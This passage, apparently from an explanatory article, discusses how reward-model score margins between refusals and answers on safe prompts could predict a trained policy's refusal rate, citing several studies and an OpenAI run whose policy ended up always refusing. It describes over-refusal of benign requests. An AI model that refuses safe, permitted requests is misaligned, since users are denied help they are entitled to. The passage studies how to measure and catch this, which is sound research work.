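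Averaging the margins over prompts first would discard information needed to predict the refusal rate. If refusals lead by 0.3 on half of the safe prompts and trail by 0.3 on the other half, the average margin is zero, but a policy that starts with a 2% refusal rate ends up refusing about 45% of the time. The average is also zero when the margin is zero on every prompt, but then the refusal rate stays at 2%.

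The test prompts should be new to the reward model and resemble real borderline requests, such as the flagged but acceptable ones from WildChat that OpenAI used. XSTest can serve as a second check if the developer did not use it to choose the reward model.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared the scores of refusals and answers directly. It used five leading reward models to score five ways of responding to the same queries, and standardised the scores within each model to make them comparable. To forecast a policy's behaviour, a developer would instead need to scale the scores as the training code will.

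It is unclear whether this measure would work in practice. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from the same model they later trained. The correlation with policy quality rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N sampling. This is only an indirect test, because they counted correct rankings and didn't use margins.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weighted wrong rankings by how much they would harm policy training. The resulting scores usually predicted policy performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

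The margins will also shift as the policy learns new ways of refusing and answering, so a developer would have to remeasure them during training, when it is also easy to count refusals directly. Testing a few hundred safe prompts at each checkpoint would have revealed that OpenAI's policy was always refusing long before the run ended.
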